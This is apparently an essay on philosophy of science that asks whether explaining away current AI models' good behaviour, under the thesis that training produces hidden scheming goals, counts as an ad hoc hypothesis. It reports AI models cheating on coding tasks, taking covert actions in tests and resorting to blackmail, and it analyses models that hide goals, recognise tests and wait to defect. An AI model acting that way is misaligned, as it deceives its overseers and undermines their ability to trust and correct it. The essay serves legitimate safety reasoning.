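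Copernicus needed no such rule. If Venus and the Earth both circle the Sun, and Venus's orbit lies inside the Earth's, Venus can never appear far from the Sun. For circular orbits of radius r (Venus) and R (the Earth), the greatest angle θ between Venus and the Sun is given by

sin θ = r/R

Venus's orbit is about 0.72 times the size of ours, which makes θ about 46 degrees. The angle can be slightly larger because the orbits are not quite circular. Copernicus's theory explained why there was a limit, but he could not deduce the 0.72 from it, so the size of the limit had to come from observations.

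Copernicus complained that earlier astronomers were like an artist who copies hands, feet and a head from different models and ends up with a monster. But he had an awkward hypothesis of his own, that the stars were much farther away than people thought. He needed it because the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year if the Earth moves, and nobody could see them do so.

Schindler calls this reply ad hoc because it clashed with the accepted background theories. That doesn't quite follow from his definition, which requires a reason from either the theory or the background, not both. Copernicus's theory did give a reason, since if the Earth moves and the stars don't seem to shift, they must be very distant. Schindler defends the Neptune hypothesis in the same way, saying that Newton's theory gave good reason to believe in another planet, given the irregularities in Uranus's orbit.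 He also states his view more loosely, calling a hypothesis ad hoc if it fails to cohere with the theory or with the background. His verdict on the stars fits only this looser version, which would require defenders of the core thesis to show that their explanation coheres with background knowledge as well as with the thesis. The stars are in fact that far away, so a hypothesis can be ad hoc on this version and still be true.

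### Waiting for an opportunity

The core thesis implies that a schemer will behave well as long as open defection would fail. We therefore don't need to add a special rule to explain its good behaviour, just as Copernicus didn't need one for Venus. We also have reason to think that open defection would fail at present, because models depend so much on people.

But the missing-opportunity reading also includes the claim that today's models already have hidden goals. The reason for believing this comes from the core thesis, and on Schindler's account it is a good reason only if the thesis has empirical support. Tom and Ruth disagree about whether it does.

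Ruth can say that Tom is arguing in a circle, because he needs the explanation to reconcile the thesis with the good behaviour, and only the thesis justifies the explanation. If this were allowed, the defenders of any theory could justify any excuse for it by citing the theory.

Tom's best answer is that other evidence can support the thesis. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Newton's theory already had more than 150 years of success with comets, tides and other planets. Le Verrier could rely on that record without assuming that Neptune existed. Tom can similarly point to models that cheat on coding tasks, and to the covert actions that Apollo Research and OpenAI found in tests of o3 and o4-mini.

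Ruth will answer that these cases show only that training can produce unwanted behaviour, which her rival thesis also predicts. Anthropic had deliberately given a hidden goal to the model that its teams audited. Tom's evidence supports a weaker thesis than the one he needs.

Schindler doesn't say how much support a theory needs before it can give good reasons for an explanation. If the core thesis needs a record like Newton's, it plainly fails. But when Copernicus published his theory in 1543, it fitted the positions of the planets about as well as Ptolemy's did, and Schindler still thinks it gave "excellent theoretical reasons" for its account of Venus. So a theory can apparently give good reasons even when a rival fits the evidence about as well. The core thesis has a better chance of meeting this lower standard.

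Whether Tom's argument is circular depends on what he wants to prove. If he claims only that good behaviour does not refute the core thesis, he is working out what the thesis implies, and Ruth has to do the same before she can say that the thesis predicted something false. If he claims that her assistant is hiding something, he needs evidence for the thesis other than the assistant's good behaviour. Schindler thinks that evidence justifies theories and that coherence only strengthens or weakens the support that evidence gives, so a thesis with no evidence gains no support from fitting with the explanation offered to save it.

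### Skill in 2023 and in 2026

The core thesis implies nothing about how clever a particular model is, so any reason for the missing-skill reading has to come from background knowledge. In 2023 that knowledge supported Tom, so the reading was not ad hoc then. Developers had trained chatbots mainly to give good single replies. The chatbots often lost track of long tasks, and most kept no memory between conversations. Researchers also knew that models get better at predicting text, in a fairly regular way, as developers give them more data, computing power and larger networks. They therefore had good reason to think that the models of 2023 could not sustain a deception and that later models would be more able to.

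Long deceptions should be harder than short ones because they give a model more chances to slip. Suppose a deception takes 100 steps, a model has the same chance of getting each step right, and any slip exposes it. If that chance is 95%, the whole deception succeeds about 0.6% of the time. At 99% it succeeds about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. Real models can sometimes recover from a mistake, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they give a reason to expect that a model could tell one convincing lie well before it could keep up a deception for a month.

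By late 2026, developers have used more computing power and trained models on longer tasks, and the models have become much better both at these tasks and at recognising tests. The same background knowledge that gave people good reason in 2023 to believe that models lacked the skill to deceive now gives them good reason to doubt it. If Tom still makes this claim in the same words, without saying which skill models lack, it has become ad hoc.

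Tom could narrow his claim to say that models cannot sustain a long deception when people are looking for it. The arithmetic gives him a reason to expect some limit, but not to place it just beyond the latest model. To place it there, he needs to know how often current models slip at each step, just as Copernicus needed measurements to work out the size of Venus's orbit.

New knowledge can also provide a reason for a hypothesis that was ad hoc at first. In 1900 Max Planck assumed that energy comes in fixed amounts, because this let him explain the light that hot bodies give off. Schindler thinks the assumption was ad hoc at the time, and Planck was unhappy with it too. Physicists then worked for decades to develop a theory that gave good reasons for it. Schindler therefore thinks it is sometimes acceptable to use an ad hoc hypothesis when nothing better is available, as long as people keep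 looking for a theory that explains it.

### Why goals might come late

The core thesis allows dangerous goals to appear later, but it does not explain why they would. If anything, it counts against the missing-goal reading. Today's models come from the same training methods that supposedly tend to produce such goals, so we would expect at least some of them to have these goals already.

Carlsmith's argument about long tasks gives a reason for the delay. Training tends to penalise long-range goals in a model that doesn't yet understand its training, so harmful long-range goals should survive only once models know a good deal about their situation.

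Schindler accepts this kind of causal explanation only if the theory behind it has empirical support. Lorentz offered a similar explanation for his hypothesis that moving bodies contract. He suggested that molecular forces, like electrical ones, travel through the aether, so motion through it might change them and shrink the body. He admitted that he had no real reason to assume that motion affected both kinds of force in the same way. In 1915 he wrote to Einstein that the contraction hypothesis would have seemed less ad hoc if he had stressed the argument about molecular forces more. Schindler concludes that Lorentz had theoretical reasons but not good ones.

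Carlsmith's argument is in a similar position, but researchers can gather the missing evidence. If they found unintended long-range goals mainly in models that had long tasks and understood their training, the missing-goal reading would have the support it needs. It would also become harder to use as an excuse, because models that recognise tests and work on long tasks come closer to meeting Carlsmith's conditions. His argument therefore gives less reason each year to expect the goals to be absent.

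### Solving a problem without explaining it

In *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, Smid (2022) defines a solution as ad hoc if it lacks either a diagnosis of how the problem arose or a good explanation to back it up, in a case where we can reasonably demand both.

His main example is the poisoned bread that killed at least five people in Pont-Saint-Esprit, France, in August 1951. Making an exception for that bread gives us a true theory, but doesn't explain what went wrong. Saying that the bread contained ergot gives us a diagnosis, but anyone who hasn't heard of ergot will ask why it matters. Saying only that the bread contained a poison explains why people died, but not which poison killed them. It is best to say that the bread contained ergot, which is a poison.

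Saying that today's models aren't capable yet is about as helpful as making an exception for that bread. Saying that they don't know when they are in training is a diagnosis, and we can support it by explaining that such a model would see no reason to pretend. The diagnosis and this explanation would together make a solution that is not ad hoc. They would still be wrong about a model that did know it was in training, but Smid treats being false and being ad hoc as separate faults.

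Smid also denies that deducing a solution from a theory is enough. Suppose Tom's theory includes the claim that no model will rebel before 2030. This year's good behaviour then follows from the theory, but Ruth would still want to know why the date is 2030. Schindler accepts deduction as a reason when the theory has empirical support, so Tom might satisfy him if the rest of the theory had a good record. Smid's demand for an explanation works better in this case.

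One of Smid's examples resembles the missing-opportunity reading. A parapsychologist claims that psychic powers fail when sceptics are present, and he can cite many failed demonstrations that fit the claim. Smid still considers the claim ad hoc. Someone who says that models misbehave only when nobody is watching can collect supporting cases just as easily. However, we understand why a shoplifter doesn't steal in front of a guard, but nobody has explained how a sceptic's doubts could stop someone from reading minds. The missing-opportunity reading therefore does well on this account. To use it in a particular case, a defender still has to explain why that model would have expected to be caught.

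### Accepting a hypothesis too soon

A scientist who faces contrary evidence can give up her theory, accept a new hypothesis that removes the conflict, or leave the conflict unresolved until she knows more. Scott (2011) argues in *Moving Too Fast* that the mistake is to accept the new hypothesis too early. Accepting it is ad hoc unless the core of the theory, the remaining auxiliary assumptions and the new evidence together imply that it is true or highly probable.

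In the seventeenth century, Franciscus Linus believed that a vacuum was impossible. When people stood a glass tube of mercury upright in a pool of mercury, a gap appeared at the top of the tube. Linus said that an invisible material he called the funiculus filled the gap and held the mercury up. Scott points out that Linus could just as well have said that the glass had tiny holes, that some gases could pass through it, or that the mercury gave off vapour. His theory gave him no reason to prefer the funiculus. He could have said that something filled the gap and admitted that he didn't know what.

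If the core thesis is true, and people would have noticed much of any misbehaviour, then the good record implies that most models lack the skill, the goal or the opportunity. Tom can accept that much, but he can't conclude that they lack the skill unless other evidence makes the other two explanations unlikely. He shifted from one reading to the next and accepted each in turn, though his evidence showed at most that one of the three was true.

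Scott's full rule is stricter because it requires us to set aside every auxiliary that helped to produce the conflict, including the assumption that people would have noticed misbehaviour. Without that assumption, models might be misbehaving unseen, and even the claim that they lack one of the three no longer follows. But under this rule, Le Verrier's explanation seems ad hoc too. If we set aside his assumption that no thin fluid was slowing Uranus down, Newton's laws no longer imply another planet. Scott says that proposing Neptune was not ad hoc, so the rule needs an exception for auxiliaries that have good support of their own. Tom could then keep his assumption if he had evidence of how much misconduct people catch.

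Scott thinks Planck's constant was not ad hoc, because it was the only one that would fit the evidence. Schindler thinks Planck's assumption was ad hoc, because no theory yet explained why energy should come in fixed amounts. This disagreement also affects the capability explanation. If tests ruled out every reading except the missing goal, Scott's view would let Tom accept that reading, but on Schindler's account Tom would still need to explain why the goals came late.

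Tom can use a hypothesis without believing it, because Scott allows scientists to treat one as a placeholder while they look for evidence. Similarly, a company can prepare for models that hide their goals without claiming that its own models do. The geologist Alexander du Toit defended continental drift by saying that radioactive heat melted the ocean floor at the edges of the continents. Scott thinks du Toit should have tested this idea before accepting it, because people then knew almost nothing about the geology of the ocean floor. Accepting it too soon did not make the main theory false, since the continents do move.

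### Elaborate false theories

A false theory can supply plenty of reasons if it is elaborate enough. Scott discusses the pre-Adamists, who think that the Bible gives the correct date for the first humans but also accept carbon dating. When human-like fossils turned out to be older than that date, they concluded that the fossils came from creatures without souls, which were therefore not human. Their other beliefs required this conclusion. Scott says that this step was not ad hoc, but that the theory should be abandoned.

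Schindler can avoid this verdict, because he requires the theory that supplies the reasons to have empirical support. But false theories can have empirical support. Ptolemy's system predicted the positions of the planets fairly well for more than a thousand years. There may also be good evidence for one part of a theory while the reasons come from another part. If an astrologer publishes an almanac with accurate tide tables, the tables are no reason to trust her horoscopes. The evidence has to support the part of the theory that supplies the reason.

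For the missing-opportunity reading, that part is the claim that models acquire goals of their own that extend beyond their current task. So Tom cannot support the reading just by listing more cases of cheating.

Schindler (2018), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Argument from Coherence*, uses coherence to defend realism, the view that we should believe our best scientific theories. *Review of 'Theoretical virtues' by S. Schindler* objects that he doesn't answer two complaints philosophers have made about earlier work on coherence, namely that the concept is unclear and that we have no reason to expect the world to be coherent. This objection weakens the argument for realism more than the charge that an explanation is ad hoc, because we can ask whether Tom had a reason for his explanation without assuming that the world is coherent. But it is a good reason not to treat coherence as proof, since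 a story about patient, scheming machines may be coherent because its author worked to make it so.

Ruth has to meet the same standard if she says that Claude Opus 4 was imitating characters in thrillers when it resorted to blackmail. She has good reason to expect imitation, given what we know about how language models learn. She has less reason to expect blackmail in particular, because characters in fiction also plead, run away and call lawyers.

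## Where the four criteria disagree and which to follow

Tom's explanation for the good behaviour of today's models passes some of the four criteria and fails others, depending on which reading he chooses and how old the models are. The table uses the invented probabilities from Tom's earlier calculations.

| Criterion | Missing skill | Missing goal | Missing opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testability | Passes. Ability tests can refute it, and by late 2026 they had refuted the broad version for the strongest models. | Passes, weakly. Audits can look for hidden goals, but we don't know how often they would miss one that nobody planted. | 2023: passes, since showing that a model can't reason about its overseers would refute it. Late 2026: barely passes, since models that recognise tests may behave well in them. |
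| Excess content | 2023: promising, since it predicts a period of clumsy, visible deception. Late 2026: doubtful, and fails if defenders have only raised the threshold. | Undecided. It predicts that training on longer tasks will produce models that give up present success for later ends. | Fails, unless a defender names an act and a situation in advance. It fits good and bad behaviour alike. |
| Bayesian plausibility | 2023: Tom falls from 0.50 to 0.47, or to 0.33 if clumsy schemers would often have given themselves away. Late 2026: he falls to about 0.08 if skill was all that models lacked. | 2023: small cost. Late 2026: the cost grows as long-range goals become more likely. | No cost and no support. A patient schemer and an honest model leave the same record. |
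| Coherence | 2023: passes, since background knowledge gave good reason to believe it. Late 2026: fails in its old wording. | 2023: weak, since Carlsmith's argument gives a reason but little evidence backs it. Late 2026: weaker, since models come closer to meeting his conditions. | Passes as far as the waiting goes. The hidden goals need evidence of their own. |

Barnett and colleagues were partly using different rows of this table from S.K. They wanted the core thesis to make predictions about systems that people can examine now, so they were asking for testability and excess content. S.K. replied that a model with bad goals would have no reason to act on them yet, which is a point about coherence. Both can be right, because an explanation can follow from a theory and still predict nothing new.

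### The schemer who waits

The missing-opportunity reading has the most varied results across the four criteria, and they all come from the assumption that a schemer behaves like an honest model for as long as open defection would fail. The core thesis implies this assumption, so the reading is coherent. But the assumption also means that good behaviour can't raise or lower our confidence in the thesis, and it leaves little to test or predict. People who agree on all the facts can therefore still disagree about the reading because they apply different criteria.

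Astronomers accept a hypothesis with a similar weakness. Light from distant galaxies is redder than expected, which they attribute to the galaxies moving away from us. Smid points out that we have little evidence of this motion apart from the reddening. But we have good reason to connect the two, because motion changes the wavelength of light and radio waves in cases where we can measure the motion separately. A police radar gun uses this effect to measure a car's speed, which anyone can check with a stopwatch. The missing-opportunity reading would have similar support if researchers had found hidden goals that arose by accident in some models, and had seen those models wait for a chance to pursue them.

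The table also makes this reading look cheaper than it is for someone who adopts it late. Wilcox (2023), in *Ad hocness, accommodation and consilience*, compares how a theory stood against its rival before the evidence with how the theory and its auxiliary hypothesis stand together afterwards. If the pair does worse than the theory did alone, the auxiliary is ad hoc. Writing x for the auxiliary, he proves that this happens exactly when

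P(e|h and x) × P(x|h) < P(e|not-h)

Wilcox's example is a man who believes the world is 12,000 years old and says that God put dinosaur fossils here to test our faith. Wilcox supposes that if the world is old, there was a 50% chance of finding such fossils. If God was testing us, we were certain to find them, but Wilcox gives such a test only a 1% chance even if the world is young. The left side is 0.01 and the right side is 0.5, so the excuse is badly ad hoc.

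Tom thought a good record had a 90% chance under the rival thesis. To pass this test, an excuse must therefore have been at least 90% probable, given the core thesis, before he saw the record. For the early chatbots, he gave only a 22.5% chance that they lacked opportunity. Multiplying that by the 90% chance that such models would behave well gives about 20%, well below the required 90%. On the figures that lowered his confidence in the core thesis to 33%, he should be only 15% confident that the thesis is true and the models are biding their time. The good record leaves his confidence in the thesis unchanged only if he was already sure that models with bad goals would behave as well as honest ones. He can't adopt that view after seeing the record and keep his original 50% confidence in the thesis.

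Wilcox's dividing line is rather strict. Suppose Tom claims only that the early chatbots lacked something they needed, which he thought 90% probable, and that such models behave as well as honest ones. The left side is then 0.81, so the explanation is ad hoc, even though his confidence falls only from 0.50 to 0.47. But Wilcox also treats ad hocness as a matter of degree, and the size of the shortfall is more useful here than the label "ad hoc".

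### Testable and false

Whether a claim is testable depends mainly on what it says and what tests people can run, and how believable it is depends on the results. The broad missing-skill claim, that models understand too little about their situation to treat tests and real use differently, was as testable in late 2026 as in 2023, but had become much harder to believe. So if Tom still makes the claim and answers Ruth's complaint by saying that it is testable, he is right, but a testable claim can still be false, as the claim that the planet Vulcan existed was.

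Conversely, evidence could confirm the missing-goal reading before anyone can explain it. Schindler discusses a similar case from physics, the Higgs mechanism, which explains how fundamental particles get their mass. Physicists had several reasons for calling it ad hoc. They had to take the masses from experiments because the theory didn't predict them, and two contributions to the mass of the Higgs particle had to offset each other almost exactly for no known reason. After experimenters found the particle, some philosophers concluded that the mechanism was no longer ad hoc because it now had independent support. Schindler disagrees because the discovery resolved none of the original complaints.

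Thorough audits might similarly show that today's models have no long-range goals without showing why training hasn't produced any. That would be enough for a company deciding whether to trust the models it already uses. But a company planning to train the next models on much longer tasks would want to know why, because the goals might appear once the reason no longer applied.

### Believing, studying and taking precautions

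We can use each criterion to answer a different question. Independent testability is about whether anyone can investigate a claim, and excess content is about whether a research programme is making progress. We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much a failed prediction should lower our confidence in a theory. Coherence is about whether the theory's defenders had a reason for this amendment or chose it arbitrarily.

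Bayes' rule is the best guide to what to believe, because it is the only one of the four criteria that gives a degree of confidence. But its answer is only as good as the probabilities we put into it. Coherence helps us choose these, because a good reason to think that models lack some ability justifies giving that claim a higher probability. The results of ability tests help even more. We should not be more confident in a claim just because it is testable, since anyone can test a newspaper horoscope. Smid also notes that string theory is currently untestable, and he knows of nobody who calls it ad hoc for that reason.

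Researchers deciding what to study should care more about testability and excess content. By these criteria, the missing-goal reading looks like the best of the three to study, because it makes a new prediction that they can check by comparing models trained on short and long tasks. They have less left to learn from testing the broad missing-skill claim on the strongest models. The missing-opportunity reading is hard to study with present methods, which is a good reason to improve those methods, for example by finding reliable ways to keep a model from suspecting that it is being tested.

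To decide how much caution to take, we need a probability and an estimate of what is at stake. Suppose a precaution costs a company £1 million and would save it £50 million if the core thesis is true, but nothing otherwise. It is worth buying if the thesis is more than 2% likely. After an early chatbot behaved well, Tom gave the thesis a probability of 47% and Ruth gave it 9%, so both should buy the precaution. Starting from the same probabilities, they ended at 9% and 1% after a much more capable model behaved well, so Tom should buy it and Ruth should not. Whether Tom's explanation is ad hoc makes no further difference, so the precaution could be worth the money even if his programme is degenerating by Lakatos's standard.

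If Tom holds the missing-opportunity reading, no amount of good behaviour will persuade him to drop a precaution. Ruth can fairly ask what other evidence would. If he has no answer, he will keep the precaution whatever anyone discovers.

### Neptune, the contraction and the fossils

We can also check the criteria against three old cases. Schindler, following the philosopher Jarrett Leplin, finds no evidence that astronomers thought the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc, even before anyone had seen the planet. Physicists did find the contraction hypothesis artificial. The Gosse dodge, the claim that fossils were in the ground from the moment of creation, is a standard example of a bad excuse.

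| Criterion | Neptune | Contraction | Gosse dodge | Case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent testability | Passes | Passes | Fails | The contraction |
| Excess content | Fails until September 1846, then passes | Fails | Fails | Neptune, before its discovery |
| Bayesian plausibility | Passes | Depends on how likely the contraction seemed | Fails for most people, but can pass for a believer | The Gosse dodge, for some believers |
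| Coherence | Passes | Fails | Fails, if recent creation lacks evidence | None of the three |

Lakatos required some of a theory's new predictions to come true, so by his standard the Neptune hypothesis was ad hoc₂ until the night Galle looked for the planet. A follower of Lakatos can fairly reply that the hypothesis had just not succeeded yet, but then we should say the same about a reading of the capability explanation whose predictions nobody has checked. His standard also makes the contraction hypothesis ad hoc, as expected, but not for the reason physicists had, since they were complaining about it long before Kennedy and Thorndike published the experiment that refuted it.

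The Bayesian result for the contraction depends on how likely physicists thought the contraction was, given the aether theory. They probably didn't consider it very likely, since Smid reports that Lorentz himself called the assumption behind it "bold".

The fossils are a harder case for Bayesians. A creationist who thinks there is a 60% chance that God would test our faith with fossils passes Wilcox's test, because that is above 50%. Wilcox acknowledges that believers may start from different probabilities, but he suggests that a creationist who had never heard of fossils might well doubt that a loving God would plant misleading evidence. Similarly, a good way for Ruth to check Tom's probabilities is to describe a new model's abilities to him without saying how it behaved, then ask how likely he thinks it is that such a model could benefit from deceiving people.

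Coherence gives the expected answer in all three cases, but this is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Schindler knew about Neptune and the contraction when he wrote his definition, so it accommodates those cases rather than predicting them. A recent creation would itself be a reason to believe Gosse's story, so the definition rules out the Gosse dodge only because it also requires the theory to have empirical support. The result for the missing-opportunity reading depends on the same requirement.

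### In the eye of the beholder

Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, thinks we should stop looking for the right criterion. He reviews several attempts to define "ad hoc" and concludes that scientists apply the term according to their own aesthetic sense, so that whether a hypothesis is ad hoc is, in a phrase Schindler quotes, "largely in the eye of the beholder". He adds that people can stop calling a hypothesis ad hoc when new data come in, which he thinks makes the term meaningless.

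The way scientists talk gives some evidence for this. Votsis quotes descriptions that the historian Gerald Holton collected from the scientific literature. Scientists called the ad hoc hypotheses they accepted "natural", "elegant" or "plausible", and the ones they rejected "contrived", "ugly" or "unnecessary". If Hunt is right, critics who call the capability explanation ad hoc are only saying that they find it ugly.

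Schindler replies that scientists plainly do treat being ad hoc as a fault in a hypothesis. He also argues that otherwise theorists could patch any theory to fit any result, and would have no rational way to choose between theories. When scientists disagree about whether a hypothesis is ad hoc, some of them may be mistaken. Schindler leaves some room for taste, because he thinks people can agree about which reasons support a hypothesis and still differ over which matter most. Tom might care more about how well his explanation fits the core thesis, and Ruth about how well it fits what we know about current models.

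In reply to the point about new data, Wilcox thinks that whether a hypothesis is ad hoc depends on when it is judged. Evidence can likewise make an improbable claim probable, but that doesn't make the word "improbable" meaningless. The missing-skill reading changed in the opposite direction. It was reasonable in 2023, but its old wording had become ad hoc by late 2026.

Smid thinks people disagree about which hypotheses are ad hoc because they disagree about what makes a good explanation. Popper, for example, thought a good explanation had to be falsifiable, so he took ad hocness to be a lack of testability. But Smid denies that the term has several meanings. If Jane wants to run in a marathon and Anna wants to organise it, it is odd to say that Jane tried to run the marathon and Anna did too, because "run" has two meanings. It is not odd to say that Lorentz once proposed an ad hoc solution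 and so did the logician Alfred Tarski.

This suggests that people use the term for one general kind of fault, but they may need several ways to detect it. Smoking and loneliness are both unhealthy, for example, but a doctor would look for the harm in different places.

Hunt is more persuasive about the term "ad hoc" than about the hypotheses it describes. Even if Tom and Ruth stopped using the term, they would still disagree about whether a model could keep up a deception for a month, and that disagreement isn't a matter of taste.

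### Measuring how well a hypothesis hangs together

Votsis agrees that people have different intuitions about which hypotheses are ad hoc, but he tries to measure one fault that many of the bad ones share. This fault is monstrousness, which means having unrelated parts.

Two parts of a hypothesis are disjointed if they have no content in common, if the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the other, and if together they imply no simple fact that neither implies alone. The same must hold for everything of substance that follows from each part. To measure a hypothesis, Votsis divides its content in two in every possible way, compares what follows from one side with what follows from the other, and counts the pairs:

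monstrousness = number of disjointed pairs ÷ total number of pairs

If 80 pairs out of 100 are disjointed, the hypothesis scores 0.8. "This is a white swan and that is a white dwarf" scores high, because the swan and the star are unrelated. A list of white swans scores lower, because its parts imply some of the same things, such as that there are at least two white swans. Votsis expects few disjointed parts, and perhaps none, in the combination of Newton's theory and the claim that Neptune exists.

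The core thesis and the claim that schemers wait for an opportunity seem to belong together too, because both concern what a model with hidden goals would do. An ability threshold chosen only because it lies just above the latest model's seems much less connected to the thesis. But we can't calculate either score. Votsis bases his measure on true frequencies and tendencies in the world, not on opinions, so we would need to know how often training produces hidden goals, which is what Tom and Ruth are arguing about.

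Votsis admits that the measure can't be applied in its current form, and that it ignores how strongly two parts are connected. He suggests that for now we might check only whether the parts are logically independent. This check is easy enough for thunderbolts and falling objects, but we learn much less from it about AI, where the important connections between a model's training, goals and behaviour are causal and probabilistic.

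### Reporting a verdict

Someone who says only that the capability explanation is ad hoc, or that it isn't, leaves out most of what others need to check the claim. A useful report would give the reading of the explanation it judges, the models and date it covers, the criterion it applies, the result, and the evidence that would change that result.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Reading | Missing opportunity: models have hidden goals and behave well because open defection would fail |
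| Models and date | The strongest models in public use, late 2026 |
| Criterion | Excess content |
| Result | Ad hoc as people usually state it, because it fits both good and bad behaviour |
| What would change it | Before a model's release, a defender names an act that would serve a hidden goal and a situation in which the model would think it safe. Researchers then observe the act, and nothing in the model's training rewarded it. |

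If Tom judged the same reading of the same models by coherence, he would have to redo the last two rows. Under "what would change it", he could put a series of clean audits by a method that had already proved good at finding goals nobody planted.
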